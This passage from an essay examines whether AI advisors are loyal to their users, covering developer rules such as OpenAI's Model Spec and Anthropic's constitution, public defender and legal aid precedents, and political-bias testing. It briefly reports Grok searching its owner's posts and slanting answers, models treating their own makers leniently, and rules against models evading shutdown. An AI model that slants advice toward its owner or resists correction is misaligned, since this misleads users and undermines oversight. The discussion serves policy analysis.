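The reply has some force. Marketing Dive cites research by an advertising trade body which found that consumers increasingly dislike AI in advertising, so they would probably take a scandal seriously. Competitors would publicize it, as Anthropic paid for Super Bowl advertising to criticize the mere presence of ads in AI assistants. Employees could also leak a memo ordering slanted answers, which could cost a company with a billion users far more than any advertiser would pay.

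But trust also makes an advisor's recommendation worth buying, and how well the fear of losing it deters a provider depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose slanted advice would earn a provider $100 million a year, and discovery would cost it $3 billion in lost business. If the chance of discovery is 2% a year, the expected loss is $60 million, so the slant is profitable. At 5%, the expected loss rises to $150 million, and the provider does better by staying honest. A provider that may not exist next year has much less future business to protect, and its users may not know how close to failure it is.

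Outsiders could make discovery more likely at fairly low cost. OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn ads off in return for fewer messages. With the company's permission, a tester could open two hundred free accounts with identical histories, turn ads off in half of them and ask every account the same questions. If the answers recommended buying something more often in the accounts with ads, they wouldn't be independent of the ads. The test wouldn't reveal whether the company had chosen a model because it led to more sales, since both groups would be using that model. To find that out, an auditor would need the company's records of which versions it compared and why it chose this one.

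## What the developer's rules let an advisor do for its user

Even a provider that took no money from advertisers or business customers would usually be offering someone else's model. A union or county that rents a model cannot promise users more loyalty than the written rules of the model's developer allow. The best-known published rules are OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released on 22 January 2026.

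### How the rules get into a model

In outline, a developer has its model answer many questions, scores the answers by how well they follow the rules, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In a method that OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, the model also learns the text of some rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers. Anthropic uses its constitution in training too. The resulting habits are part of the model, so Ruth's county could add its own instructions but couldn't remove those habits. Even someone who downloaded the model would have to retrain it to change them.

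OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do. Training can also teach a bad habit by accident, miss unusual situations, or produce the right answers for the wrong reasons. Someone who reads the Spec learns what OpenAI is aiming for, but her advisor may behave differently.

Both companies have recently relied more on the model's judgement. Anthropic's constitution replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also tells the model to use good judgement in cases its instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision adds guidance on using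 memories to work out what a person wants. Relying on judgement should help an advisor with a household like Ruth's, which no rule-writer had in mind. But if the advisor gives too much weight to her brother's job, she will have more trouble identifying a rule it broke.

### Who ranks above the user

Both companies generally rank the provider above the user. Confusingly, OpenAI calls the provider a "developer", while Anthropic calls it an "operator".

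OpenAI (2025) set out five levels of authority in the version of the Spec dated 27 October 2025. The highest level is fixed rules that nobody can override in a conversation. The next is rules that OpenAI can vary by product or type of user, followed by the provider's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context alone can override. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher one.

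The October 2026 version reorganises the Spec around five values and updates this chain of command, but users can still direct the model only within limits that OpenAI and the provider set. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

| | Model Spec (October 2025 text) | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) |
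|---|---|---|
| Who ranks above the user? | OpenAI, then the provider | Anthropic, then usually the provider |
| What may a provider restrict? | Subjects, style and many defaults | Subjects, style and many defaults, if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason |
| What can't a provider remove? | OpenAI's fixed rules, such as those on serious harm and on acting only within an agreed scope | Basic protections, such as learning what the advisor can't help with and getting an honest answer about whether it is an AI |
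| How should it handle politics? | Objectively, by default | With balance and without volunteering opinions, by default |
| What about the developer's own interests? | The model must not pursue revenue for OpenAI | They get no special weight, apart from harm to Anthropic that Claude's own conduct might cause |

Many restrictions that providers impose are harmless. In OpenAI's examples, a recipe app's assistant declines to discuss sports news, and a maths tutor keeps giving hints when a pupil demands the answer. Anyone who wants a loyal advisor will be less comfortable with another example, in which a shop tells its assistant not to bring up competitors and to steer customers back to its own products. In OpenAI's model answer, the assistant complies.

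The rule against pursuing revenue wouldn't prevent this, because it covers OpenAI and other companies that supply language models, not the businesses that rent them. Under the rule, if a user on the free plan says money is tight and asks about upgrading, the assistant should tell her the free plan may be enough. But if Ruth's electricity company gave her an advisor built on the same model, the advisor could steer her towards the company's tariffs without breaking the rule.

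OpenAI gives providers this freedom because it expects any that restrict their users too much to lose customers. This is the same argument from competition, which is weakest where people can't leave. OpenAI also points out that anyone can use ChatGPT directly, where it makes stronger promises about transparency, but that wouldn't help a claimant whose benefits office dealt only with its own agent.

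### What the rules protect

Some of the fixed rules make an advisor more loyal to its user. OpenAI forbids its models to act as enforcers of law or morality, so if Ruth mentioned her undeclared income, her advisor shouldn't report her on its own initiative. The company automatically monitors use, and after human review it may refer cases to the police when there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe danger to the public. Undeclared income is far less serious than either. Another fixed rule, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* dates to October 2025, discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. A provider couldn't properly instruct Ruth's advisor to make her distrust her friends so that she would consult it more.

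Other rules protect users by keeping the advisor within the scope they have agreed with it, even when going further seems to be in their interest. Suppose Ruth asks her advisor to draft a benefits appeal that is due at midnight, then falls asleep before approving it. The advisor should not send it, although a good lawyer might have filed it and explained in the morning. An advisor that could exceed its instructions for Ruth's own good would sometimes be wrong about what was good for her, and she could have avoided the problem by authorising it in advance to file the appeal.

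The protections are less secure for political advice. When OpenAI revised the Spec in February 2025, it told models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. It has since promised never to use its own hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. But OpenAI also describes objectivity as a default that explicit instructions, including a provider's, can override. If the county rented the model, OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT wouldn't bind the county.

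The county would face some limits. OpenAI says it won't allow anyone to use its models to manipulate people on a large scale or to erode participation in civic life. An instruction to frighten voters into supporting the tax would surely break this rule, but an instruction to answer from the county's official summary probably wouldn't.

A provider could also have its assistant avoid the subject. OpenAI tells its models not to avoid topics in ways that might exclude some viewpoints from public life if repeated widely. But providers can limit an assistant to a narrow topic such as recipes, so they can presumably limit one to household bills. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should at least tell Ruth that it can't help with the vote, so that she knows to ask elsewhere.

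### Why an advisor shouldn't obey only its user

Krier defends limits of this kind. He rejects giving sole control of an agent to any one party, such as the user, a citizens' jury, a global institution or the developer. He favors nested layers of control by law, provider and user. In his account, the law protects people outside the conversation, and providers' rules let services differ so that people can choose between them.

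The safety argument for the outer layers is strong because some people believe their interests require harming others. A man might ask his advisor to find out where his former wife has moved, write to her landlord under a false name and work out when she is alone. An advisor with unlimited loyalty would do all of this competently. If one person in 100,000 wanted help with a serious crime, an advisor with a billion users would have 10,000 such users.

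Courts can punish some of the people who use an advisor to do harm, but punishment can't undo the release of a pathogen. Krier accepts that his bargaining agents can't put a price on a catastrophe, and he leaves the state to define what agents may never do. Lawyers aren't allowed to help their clients commit crimes either, and few people would call them disloyal for refusing.

A second safety reason is that the model itself may be flawed. Anthropic asks Claude to put safety, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight, ahead of its other aims for now, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values that nobody has noticed. OpenAI forbids its models to evade shutdown or gather resources for themselves. These rules make sense, since a company that discovers a dangerous fault has to be able to correct it. But the company could use the same power to make Ruth's advisor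 less useful or less loyal to her, and under these rules the advisor shouldn't resist such an update.

Krier's scheme is less convincing where it allows rules that serve the company's own preferences, such as avoiding subjects that might damage its brand. He argues that users can go elsewhere, but he treats developers and providers as one business when they are often separate. Ruth could leave the county's advisor for her union's and find that the same developer's rules still apply. The need to stop a stalker justifies a rule that nobody can escape, but the developer's wish to avoid embarrassment does not.

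### Complaining about the company that made the agent

Hall's test in *Building Political Superintelligence* is a complaint against the company that made the model, and it separates these two kinds of rule. Suppose Ruth believes OpenAI has charged her twice and ignored her emails, and she asks an advisor built on an OpenAI model to write a complaint to the state attorney general. An accurate letter would harm nobody outside the company, so the safety argument gives the advisor no reason to hold back.

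The October 2025 Spec contains no rule against writing Ruth's complaint, and its ban on pursuing revenue for OpenAI helps her. But one of the three goals at the start of the document is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI says these goals aren't direct instructions to the model but should help settle ambiguities in the rules. A complaint can leave her advisor many doubtful points to judge, such as whether two ignored emails amount to a pattern, or whether to mention that other customers have complained. If the advisor settled each of these in the company's favour, Ruth's letter would still be polite and accurate, but weaker.

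Anthropic addresses the problem more directly. Under its constitution, Claude should help with work that would hurt Anthropic, such as a critical news story, just as it would help with similar work about anyone else. Claude should also weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that its own behaviour could cause the company. Writing a letter at a user's request should fall under the first provision. Sending the letter as the user's agent comes closer to the second, and a cautious model might confuse the two.

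Finke and Casper found that models judged controversies involving their own makers more leniently, which suggests that the worry is realistic, though judging a controversy is a different task from filing a complaint. Researchers could easily test this directly by inventing one billing dispute, changing only the company's name, and asking models from four developers to write a complaint letter about each of the four. A model would fail Hall's test if its letters about its own maker were consistently milder than its letters about the other companies and milder than other models' letters about its maker.

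OpenAI tests how well its models follow the Spec, using a small number of examples to cover as many provisions as possible. It reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Compliance has improved since GPT-4o, and the company deserves some credit for publishing a figure that fell slightly. But OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test, and an overall score doesn't show whether the failures mostly involved tone or conflicts with OpenAI's interests.

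### When Grok's political answers changed

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows what control over an advisor can look like. In May 2025, after an internal edit to its instructions, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa to people who had asked about something else. In July, users noticed that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on disputed subjects, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

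The May episode didn't require anyone to retrain the model. A change to standing instructions can reach every user of a hosted assistant almost at once, and its effect on them is much the same whether or not the company's leaders approved it. People caught this change quickly because it also affected answers that had nothing to do with South Africa. If it had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, each user would have seen a relevant but slanted reply and might have taken it for the model's ordinary view.

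The July episode is more worrying in one way, because a model could behave like this without being told to. If it has learned who owns it, it may treat the owner's opinions as a guide to its answers. Ruth's advisor could look up its maker's public statements on data-centre taxes before giving her its view. Grok's users could see the searches, but they couldn't have seen a preference absorbed in training.

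### Checking the company that writes the rules

More broadly, Hall objects that one company writes, interprets, enforces and can rewrite these documents, so no outsider can stop it from departing from its own principles.

OpenAI's internal process should make it harder for one person to insert a political opinion into the Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from many departments approves the final version. But all of these people work for OpenAI, and the departments consulted include its legal and communications teams. OpenAI also gathers public comments, and some changes in September 2025 drew on them, but the company decides which to accept.

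OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution supplemented by case law. The comparison supports Hall's argument, because judges who make case law are supposed to be independent of the people whose power the constitution limits. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases, which leaves those cases for OpenAI to interpret.

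One way to separate these powers would be to let the company keep writing the rules while an independent panel settled disputes about what they mean. Ruth could ask the panel whether an objective answer about the tax has to mention the schools. A separate tester, with access to hidden instructions and training records, would check whether the model followed the panel's rulings. Panel members would need fixed terms so the company couldn't dismiss them after an unwelcome decision. They would also need some authority over the company, either from a contract it couldn't easily cancel or from a binding legal duty.

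Hall's proposal for outside reviewers goes further, because they could halt the company's plans. But review could delay urgent fixes. If people discover that a model will help them attack hospitals' computers, the developer has to change the model's behaviour the same day. Urgent safety changes could take effect immediately and go to the reviewers afterwards. Changes to political answers, or to the ranking of users and providers, are seldom so urgent and could wait a month for comment.

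Public notice is the easiest remedy, and OpenAI already provides a fair amount of it. It announced five updates to the Spec between September 2025 and October 2026, and it publishes a log of changes. In one notice, OpenAI explained that its fixed rules would now outrank its adjustable ones, which had previously had equal authority. But these notices mostly announce changes that OpenAI has already made, so users can criticise the changes only after they take effect.

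A company can also change the advice without changing the published rules. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on questions at two of its settings, because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It accidentally shortened a third setting, Extended, too, so people who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February. If Ruth had asked about the tax during those weeks, her advisor might have stopped before it reached the end of the fiscal analysis, while still following every rule in the Spec. A useful notice would cover changes to the model, its standing instructions and the effort it puts into an answer, and would reach Ruth before she next asked how to vote.

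## Whether the state can fund an advocate that opposes it

If Ruth's county ran her advisor, she might ask it to help her appeal against the county's benefits office or to give her the best case against its data-centre tax. Many governments already fund this kind of opposition, though they seem to have little reason to. They pay lawyers to argue against them in court and broadcasters to report on their failures, and some of these arrangements have survived for decades.

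### Lawyers for people the state accuses

When Florida charged Clarence Earl Gideon with breaking into a poolroom, he asked the trial judge for a lawyer because he couldn't pay for one. The judge replied that state law let him appoint lawyers only for defendants facing the death penalty. In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that nobody too poor to hire a lawyer can be sure of a fair trial without one, so the state had to provide one. Florida retried Gideon before the same judge. This time he had a lawyer, and the jury acquitted him.

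In *Polk County v. Dodson* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one that a public defender employed by an Iowa county hadn't acted with the state's authority when she represented her client. Russell Dodson, convicted of robbery, had wanted to appeal, but his public defender, Martha Shepard, decided that the appeal was frivolous and asked to withdraw. He sued her under a civil rights law that covers only people acting with the state's authority. The Court held that once the county's office assigned Shepard to Dodson, their relationship was the same as that between any private lawyer and client, "except for the source of payment". Professional rules forbid lawyers to let whoever pays them direct their judgement, and the Constitution obliges the state to respect a public defender's independence.

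Dodson lost his claim because his lawyer was independent of the state. The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether he could sue for malpractice, and it later held in *Tower v. Glover* that public defenders who conspire with state officials against their clients have no immunity. A citizen with a public AI advisor would likewise want it to be independent of the state, and would want someone to sue if the state directed it anyway.

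Harry Blackmun, the lone dissenter in Dodson's case, thought the county had far more influence than his colleagues admitted. Its board set the defenders' pay and the number of assistants, bought their equipment and decided who counted as poor. It therefore largely determined how much time each client got, even without giving orders about any case. Blackmun cited a public defender elsewhere who had 600 to 900 cases a year and took five and a half years to file one brief. The majority accepted that state decisions could affect caseloads but didn't think this made the lawyer the state's servant.

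Caseloads are still a problem. In 2023 a national study by the RAND Corporation and several legal organisations estimated that even a low-level felony needs about 35 hours of a defender's time. At that rate a full-time lawyer could handle about 59 such cases a year, whereas a 1973 standard allowed 150 felonies.

Blackmun also pointed out that the county could issue general guidelines on which appeals its lawyers should treat as frivolous. An AI advisor would be easy to influence this way. The county could, for example, instruct it to warn users when an appeal has little chance. These warnings would sometimes save people trouble, but the county would benefit each time someone gave up, so it would have a reason to set the threshold for a warning too high.

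### Two ways to pay for a murder defence

*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) measured how much the arrangements for paying defence lawyers matter. From April 1993, Philadelphia sent every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, a nonprofit public defender. Judges appointed private lawyers, paid by the county, for the other four. A clerk followed the order in a log book, so lawyers and defendants couldn't choose each other at that stage, and the two groups should have had similar cases on average.

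Anderson and Heaton followed 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. Of those first assigned a private lawyer, 26.2% received a life sentence, compared with 19.5% of those first assigned to the Defender Association. This difference of 6.7 percentage points understates the effect of having a defender, because some defendants soon changed lawyers, often after the defenders found a conflict of interest. Being assigned to the defenders made a person only 44 percentage points more likely to have one at the formal arraignment, a later hearing. Dividing 6.7 by 0.44 gives an effect of about 15 points. After adjusting for criminal records and other differences, Anderson and Heaton estimated the effect at 16 points, a 62% reduction in the chance of a life sentence.

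Expected time in prison fell by 24%, or about two and a half years. Murder convictions fell by 19%, but this result did not remain statistically significant after Anderson and Heaton corrected for testing many outcomes. The defenders' clients were about as likely as the other defendants to be convicted of something. They pleaded guilty more often, apparently to lesser charges, which may explain much of the difference in sentences. James Anderson had once worked for the Defender Association, but he had no influence over the clerk's rotation.

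The public paid for both groups of lawyers, so the study compares two ways of spending public money, not public defenders with the lawyers a rich defendant might hire. The researchers interviewed twenty judges and lawyers to find out why one way worked so much better.

One reason was low pay. A private lawyer in Philadelphia received a flat $2,000 to prepare a case that went to trial, plus a daily fee in court. In a set of federal murder cases that could have carried the death penalty, lawyers spent a median of 436 hours on preparation. A Philadelphia lawyer who spent that long preparing would have earned less than $5 an hour for that work.

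The private lawyers also depended on judges for their next case. Defence costs came out of the court's overall budget, and judges with crowded dockets had reason to prefer lawyers who filed few motions and called few witnesses. Some appointments had been political favours. Before the study began, one lawyer, a former judge who had lost his post for taking money from a union, received 62 homicide cases in two years. Most of the people interviewed thought such patronage had become much rarer, and at least one appointed lawyer denied that the hope of more work affected how he defended people. The public defenders had salaries, worked in teams and could hire experts without asking a judge.

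A company that supplies advisors under a government contract would be in much the same position as the appointed lawyers. Suppose Ruth's county pays it a flat fee for each person who appeals against a benefits decision, and the benefits office helps decide whether to renew the contract. Even if nobody in the county asked for either, the company would save money by having its advisors read fewer documents and would please the office by winning fewer appeals.

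### Arguments that legal aid lawyers couldn't make

The right in *Gideon* covers criminal charges. For civil problems such as evictions and benefits claims, Congress created the Legal Services Corporation in 1974 to fund local legal aid groups. Congress restricted the work from the start, for instance by barring the groups from using the corporation's money for "advocating or opposing any ballot measures". Under such a rule, a public advisor could tell Ruth what the data-centre tax would do but couldn't campaign for either side. A cautious agency might also stop it from advising her how to vote.

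In 1996 Congress went much further, adding prohibitions that include class actions, representing prisoners, most lobbying and most work on welfare reform, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *About Statutory Restrictions on LSC-Funded Organizations*. These also apply to a group's money from almost every other source, so a group that accepts federal funds can't use a private donation to bring a class action. But it can give that donation to a separate organisation that takes restricted cases, according to *Restrictions imposed in 1996 appropriation provisions and continued to date*.

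*Recent Legislation* (1997), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, pointed out that the welfare rule was unusual because it limited arguments as well as cases. A legal aid lawyer could tell a court that the welfare office had misread the law, but not that the law was invalid. If a judge asked whether the law raised a constitutional concern, the lawyer "simply could not answer". If the law's validity came into question partway through a case, the lawyer had to withdraw.

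The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this ban by five votes to four in *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001). The majority reasoned that a government may control what people say when it pays them to deliver its own message, but a legal aid lawyer speaks for the client, and another lawyer already speaks for the government. It also objected that the ban would protect Congress's own laws from challenge, and that clients who couldn't afford a lawyer couldn't easily find someone else to make the barred arguments.

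Antonin Scalia replied for the dissenters that declining to pay for speech is not the same as forbidding it. He also thought the rule was even-handed, since legal aid groups could neither attack welfare laws nor defend them, and he noted that their lawyers could still tell clients why they had to withdraw. Even-handedness is a better defence of the rule on ballot measures than of this one, because Ruth will probably hear from both campaigns about the tax whatever her advisor does. But someone whose benefits have stopped may not know that the law could be invalid, so she wouldn't know to look for another lawyer who could say so. And since the law stays in force until somebody challenges it, a ban on arguing either way mostly helps the government.

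The ruling would be a useful precedent for Americans with a public advisor if courts treated the advisor as speaking for its user. A county would probably argue that the advisor was an information service delivering the county's message. That argument would be stronger if the advisor only answered questions about local services than if it wrote people's appeals.

The majority also said that Congress didn't have to fund legal aid lawyers at all, and some politicians don't want to. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Again Wants to Cut Legal Aid Funder Seeking $2.1 Billion* (2026) reports that in April the White House requested $21 million for the coming fiscal year to close down the Legal Services Corporation. It had made the same request a year earlier, but Congress provided $540 million. According to the corporation's *House advances funding bill* (2026), a House committee has since approved $268 million,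 about half the current amount. The groups the corporation funds already turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask for help, by a 2022 estimate.

### Broadcasters that report on their funders

A public advisor would do part of a legal aid lawyer's job, which is to serve a client, and part of a broadcaster's, which is to speak to everyone. Explaining the tax to the whole county, for example, is close to broadcasting.

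The BBC operates under a royal charter that guarantees its independence and lasts about ten years. The current charter runs until the end of 2027. Most of the BBC's money comes from a licence fee that households pay, so a minister who dislikes a programme can't cut its funding in the next annual budget. But the government still sets the fee, negotiates the next charter and chooses the chair. In 2023 the chair, Richard Sharp, resigned after an inquiry found that he hadn't fully disclosed his involvement in arrangements for a loan to Boris Johnson, who was prime minister when Sharp got the job. The government chooses only a minority of the board, which limits what a chair friendly to the government can do.

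Hungary had formal protections too. After winning two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, Viktor Orbán's party set up a Media Council and appointed only its own nominees, for nine-year terms. The council's president chose the head of the fund that employed the public broadcasters' staff. In a 2019 recording that Radio Free Europe later published, an editor told journalists that their institution did not support the opposition. Long terms normally protect officials from the government that appointed them, but in Hungary they protected one party's nominees from whoever might win the next election.

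In 2010, the political scientist Chris Hanretty published a comparison of several dozen public broadcasters, judging their independence partly by how often their chief executives lost their jobs. He found that broadcasters with stronger legal protection were generally more independent in practice. But a party with enough votes can rewrite the protections, as happened in Hungary, so it matters how many people must agree before the law changes.

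The United States tried to protect its public stations by putting a private nonprofit, the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, between them and Congress. The law barred federal officials from directing programmes, and Congress normally approved the money two years ahead. In 1984 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on editorials by public stations, a ruling that the majority relied on in *Velazquez*. None of these protections obliged Congress to keep funding the stations, and in July 2025 it cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the next two years. The corporation announced the following month that it would close.

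### Keeping a public advisor independent

These cases suggest four main ways a government could capture a public advisor, meaning make it serve the government instead of citizens. The safeguards in the table adapt protections that lawyers and broadcasters already have or fill gaps the cases exposed.

| Route | What has happened before | What could happen to a public advisor | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
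| Appointments | One party filled Hungary's Media Council, and Philadelphia's judges chose defence lawyers | Officials choose the people who write its standing instructions | Several bodies each choose a few board members, whose terms end in different years |
| Budget | Congress cancelled money it had promised to public broadcasting | The county pays for long answers about paying tax but only short ones about appeals | A formula sets funding for several years, and cuts wait until after an election |
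| Barred subjects | Congress stopped legal aid lawyers from challenging welfare law | The advisor may not say that a county rule could be unlawful | The agency publishes every limit, the advisor tells users when one applies, and users can sue |
| Access to files | Iowa required defenders to send the state's attorney general detailed reports on their cases | The benefits office learns who is planning to appeal | Only the user holds the key to her notes, and the agency publishes only totals |

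The routes can also work together. Congress, for example, has used funding laws to change both who governs legal aid groups and how much money they get. Recent text in the Legal Services Corporation's *LSC Appropriations* lowers one requirement for who sits on their governing bodies from 60% to 33%. This may be harmless, but few citizens would notice a similar change to the rules for their AI advisor.

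Money is the hardest of the four to protect. A legislature can usually repeal a funding formula, just as it can take back an advance payment. A constitutional right like the one in *Gideon* would be harder to take away, but the Philadelphia fees show that it wouldn't guarantee good service. Legislators could instead tie the advisor's budget to something the government wants for itself. If a county spent $10 million a year on AI for its own lawyers and benefits officers, the law could require it to spend a fixed share of that sum on advisors for the people who oppose them. If the county then spent more on its own tools, it would also have to spend more on advisors for people like Ruth.

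Safeguarding files would also make the advisor harder to inspect, so auditors would again depend on users who volunteered their conversations. A right to inspect all conversations would allow more thorough audits, but the county might eventually find a reason to use that right itself.

The professional rule in *Polk County*, under which Shepard could have lost her licence for letting the county direct her judgement, would also be worth copying. An AI advisor has no licence to lose, and a council official who writes its instructions probably doesn't either. The law could require a named lawyer from outside the county's legal department to approve every instruction that affects appeals or disputes with the county. A court could then discipline the lawyer for approving one that favoured the county. The lawyer would need a secure post, or she would be in the same position as the lawyers who relied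 on Philadelphia's judges.

### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference between lawyers and AI advisors is how quickly someone can change what they do. The Legal Services Corporation funds 129 separate organisations. If an official told all of them to stop mentioning a right to appeal, the order would work only if each director passed it on and each lawyer obeyed it. Some would refuse or resign, and others would call a journalist. Those who complied would apply the order unevenly. A public AI advisor would not alert a journalist, and one edit to its standing instructions, like the edit to Grok's in May 2025, could reach every user at once.

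*Velazquez* shows how much a state would lose by replacing legal aid lawyers. Lawyers at legal aid groups in New York themselves challenged the ban in court, together with clients, donors and local officials. They knew about the ban because it interfered with their work, and they understood which arguments it kept them from making.

One advantage of AI here is that a central instruction leaves a record. In Philadelphia, hundreds of private lawyers' cases may have suffered from slightly too little preparation, but there was no order for a court to strike down. Measuring the damage took an unusual rotation and twelve years of cases. Investigators who suspected a public advisor could look for the instruction, and removing it would correct all users' advisors as quickly as adding it had changed them. They would have a harder time if the county had instead discouraged appeals by choosing a model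 that already tended not to recommend them.

A state could also choose to give up some speed. It could fund several independent organisations to run public advisors, as it does with legal aid, and let each write its own instructions. An official who wanted to hide the right to appeal would have to persuade all of them, and Ruth could compare their answers. This would cost more than a single service, and some organisations would do the job badly. With a single service, the law could at least require two separate bodies to approve any change to answers about elections or disputes with the government. A month for public comment would suit both these changes and developers' rules.

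Someone would still have to object during that month. Few citizens will read a list of changed instructions, so the state would need to pay a small staff of lawyers and engineers to read it for them and give that staff the power to take the agency to court. Ruth should also be able to sue without having to prove that she lost anything, as with a breach of loyalty.

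## What governments can demand of advisors they do not run

Most people who have an AI advisor today get it from a company, so a government that wants to change the advice has to act on the company. It can set conditions on the AI it buys, investigate answers it dislikes, pass laws about content or order a model's withdrawal. Many of these demands are for "neutral" or "unbiased" answers. Few people would object to that as a general goal, but more would object once someone had to define a neutral answer to Ruth's question about the data-centre tax.

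### Four kinds of neutral answer

| Meaning of neutrality | What Ruth would hear about the tax | How it could still mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of the sides | The best arguments of supporters and operators, at similar length | A weak claim gets as much space as a strong one |
| Refusal to advise | The date of the vote and a link to the official summary | The county wrote the summary and wants the revenue |
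| Factual accuracy | What the evidence shows about schools, bills and jobs, however lopsided it is | Someone has to choose the evidence, and facts alone can't rank a school against a job |
| Matching the user's values | A recommendation, after questions about what matters to her | Leading questions could steer her |

These answers can contradict each other. Suppose ten other counties passed a similar tax, and the operators stayed in nine of them. An accurate advisor would tell Ruth that the threat to leave is probably empty, and the operators would call that biased. An advisor that treated both sides equally would present the threat alongside the benefit to schools and let her guess whether the threat was real. One that matched its users' values might recommend a yes to Ruth and a no to her brother. An auditor comparing those two replies could wrongly conclude that the advisor was inconsistent,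 when it had served both users well.

Treating political parties equally wouldn't settle much here either, since a local tax can divide both parties. In a country with fifteen parties, it would also be unclear whether one with 1% of the vote deserves as much space as the government.

Loyalty is closest to the fourth meaning, but it also requires accuracy, because Ruth can't apply her values to false information. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports complaints that chatbots recommend candidates and get voting facts wrong. Refusing to advise would address the first complaint, but it wouldn't help someone who was given the wrong registration deadline. That error can stop someone from voting, even though it favours no party.

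### How developers test themselves

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) mainly tests equal treatment. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Another AI model then judged whether the two replies were equally thorough and willing. Among the models tested, all of them now old, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

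In the same test, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28%. A model can therefore get an excellent score for even-handedness by writing equally one-sided essays for both sides, which is fair to the two campaigns but not much use to a voter who asks only once.

OpenAI published its own test a month earlier, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with phrasing that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checked the answers for five faults: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. It estimated that under 0.01% of real ChatGPT replies showed any sign of political bias, which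 could still be nearly 100,000 replies a day if ChatGPT produces a billion daily.

Publishing the methods is valuable because it lets outsiders repeat the tests. But each company chose the topics and decided what counted as bias, and neither test covers an advisor with years of memories. Ruth's advisor could write two good essays about the tax and still mention only her brother's job when she asked how to vote.

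### What Washington can require as a customer

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and be charged for removing its model.

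The order uses two of the four meanings, accuracy and equal treatment, but gives no guidance for when they conflict. It also singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a leading example of "ideological dogmas". Some of its complaints describe real faults, such as an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. Still, companies could tell from the order which party's idea of bias the government was most likely to punish.

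The White House budget office gave the details that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It told agencies to obtain at least a vendor's acceptable use rules, technical summaries, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies that want more can ask about hidden instructions, content filters, tests using pairs of political prompts, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts little scrutiny.

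The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, proposed tougher terms in June 2026. An earlier draft had asked contractors to make commercial efforts to keep a model unbiased. The June draft required them to "ensure" that it was unbiased (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Officials could run surprise tests and would have to reveal their questions only if they used the results against the contractor.

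Secret questions make it harder for a company to train its model to pass. They also leave the company guessing what officials consider neutral, and the safest guess will usually be whatever the current president thinks. Microsoft, Palantir and Nvidia were among the firms that objected to the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the clause on 1 October, before formal rulemaking and with some of the changes commenters had wanted (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), with a starting date of 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon also sent guidance on the two principles to its own buyers in October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

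None of this binds Ruth's county or the company that sells her an advisor. But training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a company that wants federal contracts may adjust the model it sells to everyone. Vendors can meet the executive order's neutrality principle less intrusively by disclosing their instructions, specifications and test results. If companies published those documents for all customers, Ruth would benefit from a rule written for federal agencies.

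### A demand letter and the First Amendment

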